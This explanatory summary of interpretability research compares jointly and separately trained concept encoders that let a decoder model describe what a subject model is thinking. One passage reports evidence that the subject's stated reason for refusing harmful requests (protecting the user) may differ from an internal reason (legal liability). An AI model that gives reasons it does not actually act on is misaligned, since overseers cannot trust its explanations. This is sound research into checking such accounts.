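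Another experiment favoured the separately trained encoder, a sparse autoencoder. The researchers added a known idea, such as "oceans", to the subject's internal vectors and looked up the descriptions of the 16 concepts that matched it most closely. Both encoders nearly always had at least one related concept, but the sparse autoencoder had more whose descriptions fitted the idea directly. Across the two experiments, joint training made the list more useful to the decoder but gave people worse descriptions than separate training did.

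As the amount of training data increased, the scores for the jointly trained concepts improved, then began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues saw the same levelling off in sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the subject's predictions. Only the unchanged subject read the output of those autoencoders, so there was no decoder that could learn a code. The levelling off therefore seems to come from training the concepts to be useful for prediction, whether or not the model that reads them also changes, rather than from a code developed by the encoder and decoder.

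A description can miss what a concept contributes, as in one of the paper's examples. The subject had been told that its user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user then asked about hormonal imbalances. Two of the active concepts that the researchers list as relevant had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which appear nowhere in the conversation. These concepts probably help the decoder infer that the user is male, but a person who took the descriptions literally would think the conversation was about someone called Luis.

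The descriptions are based on passages where a concept is most active, so they may not fit passages where it is only moderately active.

Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers from the decoder. When the subject refused 50 harmful requests, it usually gave protecting the user as its reason, but the decoder gave legal liability about half of the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers take as evidence supporting the decoder's answers.

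That support is limited because the same description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many other requests. A similar check on arithmetic is better supported. The subject often judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what the subject was thinking about. Concepts related to dates were active in more than 90% of these cases, and earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons in the subject corrected the mistake.

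Researchers could get similar evidence about the refusals by setting the legal concept to zero and asking the decoder the same question again. The decoder receives nothing from the subject except the list of concepts, so if it still gave legal liability as the reason, it must have got that answer from other concepts or from its own training.
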